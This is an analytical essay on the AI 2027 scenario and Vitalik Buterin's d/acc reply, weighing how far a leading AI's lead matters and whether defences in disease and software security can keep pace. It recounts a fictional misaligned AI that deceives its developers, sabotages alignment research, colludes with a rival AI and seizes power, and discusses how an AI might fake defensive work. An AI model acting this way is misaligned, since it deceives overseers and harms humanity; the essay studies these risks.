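# Capability diffusion and the single-leading-AI assumption in defensive replies to AI 2027

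## What do AI 2027 and the defensive replies to it say?

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it online in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over the work of AI research and then overtake humans at everything else. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster, and Larsen and Dean had worked on AI policy. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material as a narrative. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one ending in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control, and another, the race ending, in which the company carries on and humanity dies.

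In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain hands its research to its own AIs during 2027, and each helps build the next. By September it has Agent-4, which is a better AI researcher than any human and is secretly working against the company. Staff find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. With the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-5 wins the American government's trust and makes a deal with DeepCent's AI against the humans. In 2029 the two governments replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, and believe this is a peace settlement. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in the major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

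In AI 2027, Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This happens because OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process does not distinguish honest answers from ones that merely look honest, so it rewards looking honest. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must and daydreams about someone abolishing them.

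The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' modal year for human-level AI, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later, as they explained in a note of November 2025. Readers can easily mistake the title for a prediction that the story's events will start in 2027. Lifland's median for the story's first big milestone, an AI that does all the coding of the best engineer but faster and cheaper, was 2030. A later arrival would leave more time to build defences.

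### Buterin's reply

Most of the scenario's critics have disputed its dates, but Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain (Fortune, 2023), did not. He also takes the danger seriously. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent.

In *My response to AI 2027*, posted on 10 July, Buterin (2025) disputes the scenario's assumption that the leading AI acquires "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. He sets aside the timeline debate and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He thinks the scenario contradicts itself, because even in its pessimistic world medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation that can do that can also clean its air, catch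 new pathogens early and harden its computers, which makes the sudden, clean mass killing in 2030 implausible.

Buterin denies that the leading AI must end up with a *decisive strategic advantage*, the field's term for a superiority large enough to defeat all rivals combined. A country with the world's largest navy lacks this advantage if the other navies together could sink its fleet, but it would have it if it could disable every other country's radar and missiles in one afternoon. The alternative is a *multipolar* world, in which several actors or AIs have comparable power and none can dominate the rest, as in the Europe of the nineteenth-century great powers. Buterin thinks policy can push the world towards either condition.

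Buterin's policy advice follows from this. He still wants to slow superintelligent AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he still favours alignment research and more openness from AI companies. But he disagrees with the many people in AI safety who hope that a well-meaning developer will reach superintelligence first and keep everyone safe. He regards a single dominant AI as itself the danger, since nobody could correct it if it turned out misaligned. The same objection applies to the scenario's happy ending, where survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread enough to keep a balance of power, though he explicitly does not claim that speeding up the most advanced AI is good as long as the result is open source.

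Buterin's description of the scenario is a little unfair, because other actors also advance in it. DeepCent's AI is superhuman by early 2028, and by 2029 both countries have insect-sized killer drones, bird-sized drones to hunt them, and new missile interceptors. Plenty of defensive technology exists, but two AIs that have agreed to cooperate against the humans design and run it. People in the race ending lose partly because the leader is so far ahead, and partly because the one rival that might have stopped it is not on their side. Buterin allows for this in passing. One of his preconditions for a successful defence, and a very important one, is that the authorities in charge of physical security, human or AI, are not all puppets of Consensus-1.

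### d/acc

The reply applies *d/acc*, an idea Buterin proposed in late 2023 in his essay "My techno-optimism". The essay answered a manifesto for technological optimism that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published earlier that year. The name is a play on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

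The clearest statement of the programme is Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up published that January. Buterin argues that people should build technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to central authorities. His examples include sewage monitoring that detects epidemics early, filtered indoor air, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. He links the programme's defensive and democratic halves because he thinks small, free communities can survive where defence is easy, citing Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

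Buterin explains the combination by taking away one ingredient at a time:

- Without the emphasis on defence, decentralised technology may prevent one group's dictatorship, but the world stays permanently exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. It also gives no answer to AIs disempowering humans as a whole.
- Without decentralisation, the centre can itself be the source of the risk. He points to government-funded virus research as a possible origin of Covid, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the disease was airborne.
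- Without acceleration, humanity forgoes the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

His aim is safety "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". An air filter, for example, removes a pathogen no matter who released it, and using one doesn't require deciding who deserves to govern.

AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They said d/acc would be fine if human-level AI were fifty years away, but it may be three years away, and superintelligence may follow three years later. That is too little time to refit the world's buildings and software, so someone has to slow the dangerous technology as well. In January 2025 Buterin largely accepted this. He proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into. If that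 proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops the hardware from running unless three international bodies sign off every week.

By July he had added a second answer, that if AI is strong enough by 2030 to cover the prairies with factories, it is also strong enough to fit sensors and filters in buildings by then. Fast AI progress leaves defenders fewer years to prepare but lets them do much more in each one. This argument works only if the defenders have such an AI, so a programme about air filters and secure software came to depend on how evenly AI is distributed.

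### The premise and its three parts

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an AI ability from its first developer to other companies, to states and to the public. The defensive reply assumes that if strong AI spreads among many holders, defenders will keep pace with the leader, and takeover (AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes) will become much harder.

- Rivals stay close. The leader never gets so far ahead that the next-best AIs become irrelevant.
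- Some rivals are trustworthy. At least one of the near-equal AIs really works for the people it is supposed to protect, and does not join the leader or pursue a plan of its own.
- Near-equal ability is enough for defence. A somewhat weaker AI can block a somewhat stronger one, at least well enough for people to survive.

The premise needs all three conditions. In the race ending, DeepCent's AI is close enough to the leading AI in capability to be worth bargaining with, but it is not trustworthy and makes a deal at humans' expense. If attack is much easier than defence, honest defenders with nearly equal capabilities may still die from a pathogen that they would have countered a month later. Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up.

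If each of the three claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 34 per cent. They are probably not independent, and at least one link between them lowers that chance. A close race gives every developer a reason to skimp on safety, which makes its AI less trustworthy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee uses the close race to justify keeping Agent-4 running.

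Buterin himself has made one of the best arguments against rivals staying close. His 2023 essay discussed what he calls "polytheistic AI", a world with separate AIs for every country and perhaps every company and person, so that no single one can take over. He saw its appeal but doubted that it would last. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away.

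Suppose, for illustration, that a follower always trails the leader by six months. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as able. If AI then speeds up AI research until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lag covers six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as able even though the follower has not slowed down. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, in which one discovery lets whoever makes it also make all the later ones first.

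He did not withdraw this worry in 2025. The July post treats the balance of power as something people would have to maintain deliberately, which is compatible with thinking it unstable when left alone. So the post gives a reason to want rivals to be close in capability, but very little evidence that they will be.

### Three kinds of spread

"Spreading AI" can mean that several companies have it, that several states have it, or that anyone can download it. People who argue about diffusion often switch between these meanings, even though the consequences for safety are quite different.

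Several companies in one country might have comparable systems, each kept on its developer's own servers. Each company could then watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw its model, and one government could regulate them all. That government could also merge them, so a balance among the companies may last only as long as the government wants it to. In *AI 2027* the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing American companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

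States are harder to merge, because no government can seize another's datacentres without something close to a war. If an AI captures one government, the others may therefore still be able to resist. But diffusion among states also creates an arms race with no outside authority to police it. Each side fears that a pause would hand the lead to the other, and each is likely to put its best AI into its armed forces. Buterin considers militaries the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, partly because governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. The kind of diffusion that best survives the capture of a single government therefore also gives strong AI to militaries, the actors he least wants to have it.

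An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 3, is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. By contrast, users can only send requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, which runs on servers the company controls. Releasing weights publicly makes AI available to those who may never get it through rivalry between companies or states, such as a small country, a city, or a person who wants an AI that nobody else controls. Buterin wants individuals to run such AIs locally to help them resist manipulation.

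Open weights also reach everyone else, and no one can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. In AI 2027, outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. Its safeguards hold as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but the government sees a significant chance that terrorists with the weights could destroy civilisation.

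Anyone who obtained the weights would also need enough hardware to match OpenBrain, which runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in parallel. A town with the same weights might have the hardware for only a handful of copies. That could be plenty for checking the software in its own waterworks, but far too few to keep up with OpenBrain's research.

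## How far ahead is the leading AI in AI 2027, and why is that enough to win?

Measured in months, OpenBrain never gets very far ahead. *AI 2027* puts the other leading companies three to nine months behind it in late 2025. A few months later, several publicly released AIs, including one open-weight model, match or beat Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. It steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027 and is only two months behind in August. It is still two months behind when the committee votes on Agent-4 in October, and three months behind in November.

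The followers are somewhat further behind than this suggests. By the time the open-weight model catches up with Agent-0, OpenBrain has Agent-1 working on its research. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 to the public yet. Its American competitors also end up behind DeepCent, and in July 2027 they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January. That puts them about six months behind OpenBrain, unless they too are holding back something better. They call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support.

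OpenBrain doesn't own most of the hardware either. In August 2027 it has 20 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. American companies, including OpenBrain, have 70 per cent, so its American competitors together have two and a half times as much as it does. China has 10 per cent, nearly all of it working for DeepCent. In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's hardware supplement, Dean (2025) expected the two or three largest developers to hold 15 to 20 per cent of the world total each by the end of 2027. A company with 15 per cent would have three-quarters as much computing power as OpenBrain. The forecast therefore allowed for near-equal American rivals, and hardware alone doesn't explain why they drop out of the story.

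### Why a few months might be enough

The idea that a short lead could be decisive is older than AI 2027. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about decisive strategic advantage in 2014, and Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, connected it with a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI becomes superhuman so quickly that humans lose control of it. Sotala points out that if this can happen, giving the AI the right values on the first try becomes much more important.

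Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could have the same result. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. During the original, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the past three centuries the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years before. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough at 10 to 100 times the speed.

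He later realized he had been wrong to assume that a company could keep a lead of about a year while the general pace of research increased. If everyone speeds up together, the same lead in discoveries amounts to less time. Suppose every company makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has made 100 that nobody else has. The leader is a year ahead. If published research then allows every company to make 1,000 a year, those 100 discoveries put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 discoveries that nobody else has, which means producing much of the acceleration itself and hiding the results.

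In AI 2027, OpenBrain's own AIs do its research, and it shares their discoveries with nobody. DeepCent gets some of the discoveries through spies until August 2027, when American wiretaps on OpenBrain's staff catch the last spy.

### From months to years of research

AI 2027 measures AI's effect on research speed with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

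The product of a follower's lag and the leader's multiplier is the gap in ordinary research time, which is how long human researchers would need to make the same progress without AI.

| Follower | Lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | Gap in ordinary research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company four months behind, early 2026 | 4 months | 1.5 | 6 months |
| American competitors, July 2027 | 6 months | 10 | 5 years |
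| DeepCent, August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | about 4 years |
| DeepCent, September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | about 8 years |

In mid-2026, when DeepCent is six months behind, the same calculation gives a gap of nine months of research time. DeepCent then cuts its calendar lag by two-thirds in little more than a year, but the gap in research time still grows about elevenfold.

The 2027 figures in the table are too high, though, because they apply OpenBrain's current multiplier to the whole lag, and OpenBrain was moving more slowly at the start of it. Two months before August, its multiplier was 10, the same as DeepCent's in August, so the scenario is consistent on this point. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose steadily between the dates given, DeepCent's gap is about three years in August and about five in September.

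The lead is smaller still because the multiplier covers only algorithms. In the scenario, better algorithms account for about half of ordinary AI progress and more computing power for the other half, and AI doesn't speed up the supply of chips in the same way. When OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, its overall progress is only about five times the normal rate. Counting both halves, DeepCent is about a year and a half behind in August and two and a half years behind in September. The September gap is still large, roughly the time between GPT-4 and the best models of late 2025, but much smaller than eight years.

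How much such a gap matters depends partly on how much research separates one kind of AI from the next. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long humans would take to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no extra chips. They guessed that humans would most likely need about four years to get from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to one that can do all of the research. An AI vastly better than the best human researcher would take another 19 years, and superintelligence in every field another 95.

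In August 2027 DeepCent is roughly one milestone behind. It has something like an AI that can write any program, while OpenBrain has one that can also decide which programs are worth writing. By December OpenBrain has superintelligence, and a follower three months behind would have something like Agent-4.

These estimates are very loose. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. The story also moves faster than their median forecast, which put superintelligence in April 2028 if the coding milestone came in March 2027. Even eight years is well short of the thirty in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, although a year of naval engineering is hardly comparable to a year of research on algorithms.

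### When the sum stops working

A high multiplier can't keep producing years of progress if there is little left to discover. A box in *AI 2027* gives an example. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 has been halving every year, and the multiplier suddenly jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers hit hard limits. They would use up five to ten years' worth of discoveries in 18 to 37 days.

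This limit helps a follower. A leader two months ahead would reach it within about five weeks and stay there, and the follower would arrive two months later with equally good algorithms. After that, the leader's only advantage would be whatever it had done during those two months. The gap keeps growing only if somebody keeps finding new kinds of AI with higher limits. In the scenario, Agent-4 does this in time, inventing a different design for Agent-5 when its own is close to its limit.

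In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that the group's original timelines model wrongly treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress. This would be right only if the next discovery were as easy as the last. An AI that made researchers a million times faster would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to perfect. He thinks the mistake affected the forecast of when AI would automate coding. The forecast of what follows avoids it, he says, because it is based on estimates of how long humans would need to advance from each stage, which already allow for discoveries getting harder.

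Chips are the other constraint. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working around the clock. They speed up its algorithmic progress only 50-fold, because their experiments have to wait for hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly think an AI that makes programming 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about five times faster, since somebody still has to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next one. If programming took up half of the research time and nothing else changed, even instant programming would only double the pace of research.

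If experiments are the bottleneck, OpenBrain's American competitors should benefit greatly from having half of the world's computing power. A few companies with slightly worse AIs and far more chips might well keep up, particularly if they pooled their results, so the scenario needs some reason why they don't.

### What happens to the competitors

One reason the lead could be enough is that the first superintelligences could use it to prevent rivals from appearing at all, as Kokotajlo (2025) suggested in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a series of comments on Buterin's post. They might manoeuvre politically for a merger, or sell products so much better that the other companies go out of business. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the American companies do merge, and in both endings the White House has a plan to seize their datacentres.

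Lifland told AXRP about a quieter way for the leader to win. A chip is worth more to whoever has the better AI to run on it, so the leader might buy computing power from companies that can't use it as well. He also suspects that the government will favour one company. If officials use that company's AI all the time and follow its chief executive's advice, he thinks the company can probably crush its competitors even if their AIs are nearly as good.

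I find this a more persuasive explanation than the arithmetic of how a small lead becomes a large one, because it doesn't depend on a guess about research speed. But it doesn't have to favour the leader. After reading about Agent-4 in the *New York Times*, a president might give OpenBrain's chips to someone else.

The other reason is that none of the competitors has an aligned AI. Kokotajlo said that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so Buterin's proposal to give individuals loyal AIs of their own could not be carried out. He allowed that academics or some minor company might learn to align a human-level AI in 2028, but he thought that would be too late, and that OpenBrain's AIs could delay them with regulation and distractions. Lifland replied that it might matter more whether humans could learn to *detect* misalignment by then. The AIs would have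 to hide any method that exposed them, perhaps for a long time, and an AI only somewhat smarter than humans might struggle to do that.

If every strong AI is misaligned, people can still order one to build their defences and watch whether it does the job. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of AI takeoff influenced the group's newer one, suggested that OpenBrain's staff ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for fifty of their own, and treat a great idea missing from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo compared the AI to OpenAI, which could be pioneering ways to keep its own power accountable. He thinks it should be, but few people take its failure to do so as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus that it ought to. An AI could likewise fund plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it. Davidson granted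 that a real company probably wouldn't check so carefully.

### The argument over six months

Kokotajlo conceded to Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, including a bioweapon, and that a friendly superintelligence working with a technology company could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. But he wrote that a six-month lead is probably too big when AI is improving as fast as it does in the scenario. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or find a way to undermine their countermeasures.

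He said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI even while AI was automating its own development. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected a careful company to lose more than three months to the *alignment tax*, the time or performance a developer gives up to make its model safe.

Suppose two companies are level, and one spends four months on safety while the other spends none. The first is now four months behind. If it had started three months behind, it would now be seven months behind, which Kokotajlo thinks is too far. On this view, even a three-month gap between companies is too large, because the AI that people would want defending them will probably belong to the company that spent the most time making it safe.

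Kokotajlo's three-month figure is an expectation, and he gave no measurement to support it. The multiplier makes it harder to assess. If AIs speed up safety research as much as other research, three months at a multiplier of 25 equals more than six years of ordinary alignment work. An alignment tax of more than three months would then mean either that alignment is an extremely long project or that developers can't trust their AIs to help with it. In the scenario they can't, because Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it.

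A careful company can also use its lead to work on safety. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is only a few months ahead and happens to solve alignment in time. Lifland told AXRP that the group tried to write a happier ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic. So if the most careful company happens to be in front, the close competitors Buterin wants would leave it less time for safety work before a less careful company passes it.

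Davidson questioned whether six months matters so much. Replying to Kokotajlo, he argued that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so does the takeover itself, so a defender who starts six months late should be fine. He concluded that people should be much happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and warier of merging all AI development into a single project.

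The scenario's figures support him on construction. In 2028 the new robot economy doubles in about a year, or somewhat sooner with help from the human economy. If two countries build equally good robots at that pace, the one that starts three months earlier has about 19 per cent more of them at any given moment, and a six-month lead gives it about 41 per cent more. Either lead is useful, but nobody would expect it to be enough to defeat all rivals combined.

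However, OpenBrain's AI gains influence over the government before it builds robots. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November 2027. By December, probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting it. When the factories are built later, nobody in authority is trying to stop them. Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits until 2030 to start killing people because it has little to lose by waiting. Davidson's point holds for a war fought with drones and pathogens, but a contest for the government's trust can be over in a couple of months.

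This also makes the lag of other American companies matter more than China's. An AI from one of those companies might be in a position to warn an American president about Agent-5, while a Chinese AI would not be, however good it was. In the scenario, the other American companies are about six months behind.

### What the authors have changed since

The scenario's authors no longer think a single clear leader is the most likely case. Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, and the natural default was to assume it would stay ahead. By the time they were close to publishing, several companies looked close, but changing the number of leaders would have required changes throughout the story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have foreseen it. OpenAI had led mostly because it was early to use far more computing power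 than anyone else, and that advantage would last only if computing power became concentrated.

Dean's forecast had the leading company alone reaching a fifth of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. So far, computing power hasn't become that concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, measures it in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million at the end of 2025, which is less than a quarter of the total.

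Kokotajlo has also said that the race is closer than he had realised. He still thinks a single leader is a reasonable guess, because he attributes the current closeness to OpenAI faltering and expects some company to regain a lead of a couple of months within a few years. That lead is smaller than the three to nine months in the original scenario. He also assumes that a lead of that size is normal in the industry, which is disputable because researchers change employers, talk to one another at parties and publish some of their results, all of which helps whoever is behind.

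In early 2026 the group's organisation, AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario without the single leader. Two American companies enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, but they fall further behind over the summer and merge in October. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. So the group has given up the large initial lead, but it still expects small leads to grow and companies to combine. Kokotajlo's latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, doesn't revise this forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a July interview with him, describe the scenario as a proposal and not a prediction.

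AI Futures Project's updated *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. A lag of a few months before then therefore represents less research progress than the original figures implied.

The new model also includes a condition under which AI progress accelerates itself, which bears on Buterin's older worry that whoever is slightly ahead will pull away. Lifland explained it to AXRP with two quantities, β and M. To make AI software ten times more efficient, researchers must multiply the total research done so far by 10 to the power β. The better AI then has better judgement about which experiments to run, which multiplies the rate of useful research by 10 to the power M. If M is greater than β, each improvement speeds up research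 by a larger factor than the total must grow for the next improvement, so growth is faster than exponential. If β is 2 and M is 1, a tenfold better AI does research ten times as fast but needs a hundred times the accumulated total for its next tenfold gain, so growth slows down. If β is 1 and M is 2, growth speeds up and the leader pulls away.

The group estimates β from the record of AI progress since the early 2010s. It estimates M partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and Lifland says much uncertainty remains. His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. The equivalent stretch takes nine months in the scenario, although it starts from a somewhat more capable AI.

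A two-month lag is more than a fifth of a nine-month takeoff, a twelfth of a two-year takeoff, and less than 2 per cent of a ten-year one. In a ten-year takeoff, a company two months behind would nearly always have an AI almost as good as the leader's.

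## Why might a slightly weaker AI be enough to defend with?

A defender whose AI is slightly weaker than the leader's may still be able to defend itself, because attack and defence are rarely equally hard. Researchers call their relative difficulty the *offence-defence balance*. When it favours defence, as it does for an army behind a good wall, the weaker side can hold out. But even the stronger side may be unable to protect itself if attack is easier.

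Buterin thinks defenders can have the advantage in the three fields where a hostile AI would most need to win: disease, computer security and persuasion. He gives different reasons for each field, and some are much better than others.

### Disease

In the race ending of AI 2027, Consensus-1's pathogens spread quietly until almost everyone is carrying them. Buterin wants to stop airborne diseases from spreading. A disease's *basic reproduction number* is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If precautions push new infections per case below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

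Buterin multiplies the effects of three precautions. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that detect infection within hours, so that people can stay at home, would cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Since 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, he estimates that together they would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and he says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

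Epidemiologists usually put the reproduction number of measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut lowers 18 to 1, which is just enough to stop an outbreak from growing. A tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, fails his test because it leaves the number between 1.2 and 1.8. At 1.8, each round of infection is nearly twice as big as the last, and the fifth is about 19 times the size of the original group.

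The three factors are also rough guesses, and multiplying them is right only if each precaution prevents the same share of whatever infections the others leave. Suppose a person with measles would infect 18 others, 15 in public buildings and 3 at home. Filters alone prevent nine-tenths of the infections in public buildings, which leaves 4.5 infections, a fourfold cut. Fast testing alone sends people home early enough to prevent four-fifths of the infections in public buildings, which leaves 6, a threefold cut. Together they leave 3.3, because neither prevents infections at home. Stronger immunity brings this down to 2.2, a total cut of about eightfold, and measles still spreads. Filters in people's homes would help, but would mean equipping far more buildings.

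Measles is an unusually hard test, however. An eightfold cut in transmission would easily stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3. If transmission falls well below the threshold, so that each case causes half a new case on average, a release that infects 1,000 people leads to only about 1,000 further infections. The attacker then has to expose about half of the victims directly, and a dozen releases can no longer reach most of humanity.

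Such precautions suit a slightly weaker AI because using a filter doesn't require outthinking an opponent. Buterin also wants environmental monitoring that can read unfamiliar genetic sequences. Standard PCR tests find only sequences that someone already knows to look for, so they could miss a new pathogen.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities (2023)* warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Buterin answers that if the world has cured ageing by 2029, people in 2030 should have wearable devices that make and inject treatments on the spot. This assumes that treatments are as easy to design as diseases, which his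 case for air filters does not.

He concedes that his biological argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them.

### Software

Buterin expects that developers will eventually be able to make software truly secure, although many security professionals think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly as people find them. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code and fix what it finds before release. They could also use AI for *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

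Buterin still expects some bugs to survive, because people will fail to specify exactly what they want and companies will prefer more features to higher standards in programs where security matters little. He doesn't think either problem would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive". His evidence, a chart of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, is fairly thin. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write code without such flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 supposes.

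In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model why a weaker defender might win here. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. On average, the defender misses A × (N − D) / N of the flaws the attacker found. Once a side has found all N flaws, it gains nothing by searching further.

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws and a defender who always does 80 per cent as much searching as the attacker. Effort is in units that would each find one flaw.

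| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 125 | 100 | 0 |

At first, more searching on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. In the last row the attacker is still 25 per cent stronger but gains nothing from it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They add that the defender does even better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. AIs that companies train in similar ways could easily do this.

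The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the defender's AI can recognise every flaw if it looks for long enough. If five of the 100 flaws are too subtle for the weaker AI to recognise, it won't find them however long it searches. A small difference in ability could then matter even at the end of the search.

### What happened when defenders got better AI

In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, tried something close to what Buterin describes. It had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 flaws that month, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. AI found 271 of them, including 180 that a malicious webpage could exploit as soon as somebody visited it.

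The bug reports had also improved. Mozilla recalled in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that a few months earlier, AI-generated reports had mostly been a nuisance because they were easy to produce, plausible but wrong, and slow to check.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to Mozilla's claim that defenders could now win decisively in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). He agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write the fixes and get them to users quickly.

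Defenders had not found every flaw, though. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had helped find 81 more previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing other programs, describes fixing every bug that an OpenAI tool had found early in the year. He signed up for Anthropic's scanner in October, and two weeks later he received 372 new reports, among which he spotted no false alarms.

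These cases suggest that in late 2026 a better model or search method could still find flaws in software that an earlier one had thoroughly checked. A defender with a slightly weaker AI would have missed some of those flaws. The cases don't show that the supply of flaws is endless, because Firefox's developers keep adding code and some of the 81 may be new. The evidence from the Linux operating system is more hopeful. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), Linux's creator passed on a colleague's report that fixes in one part of the system were arriving faster than new bug reports, though he thought most other parts had not reached that point.

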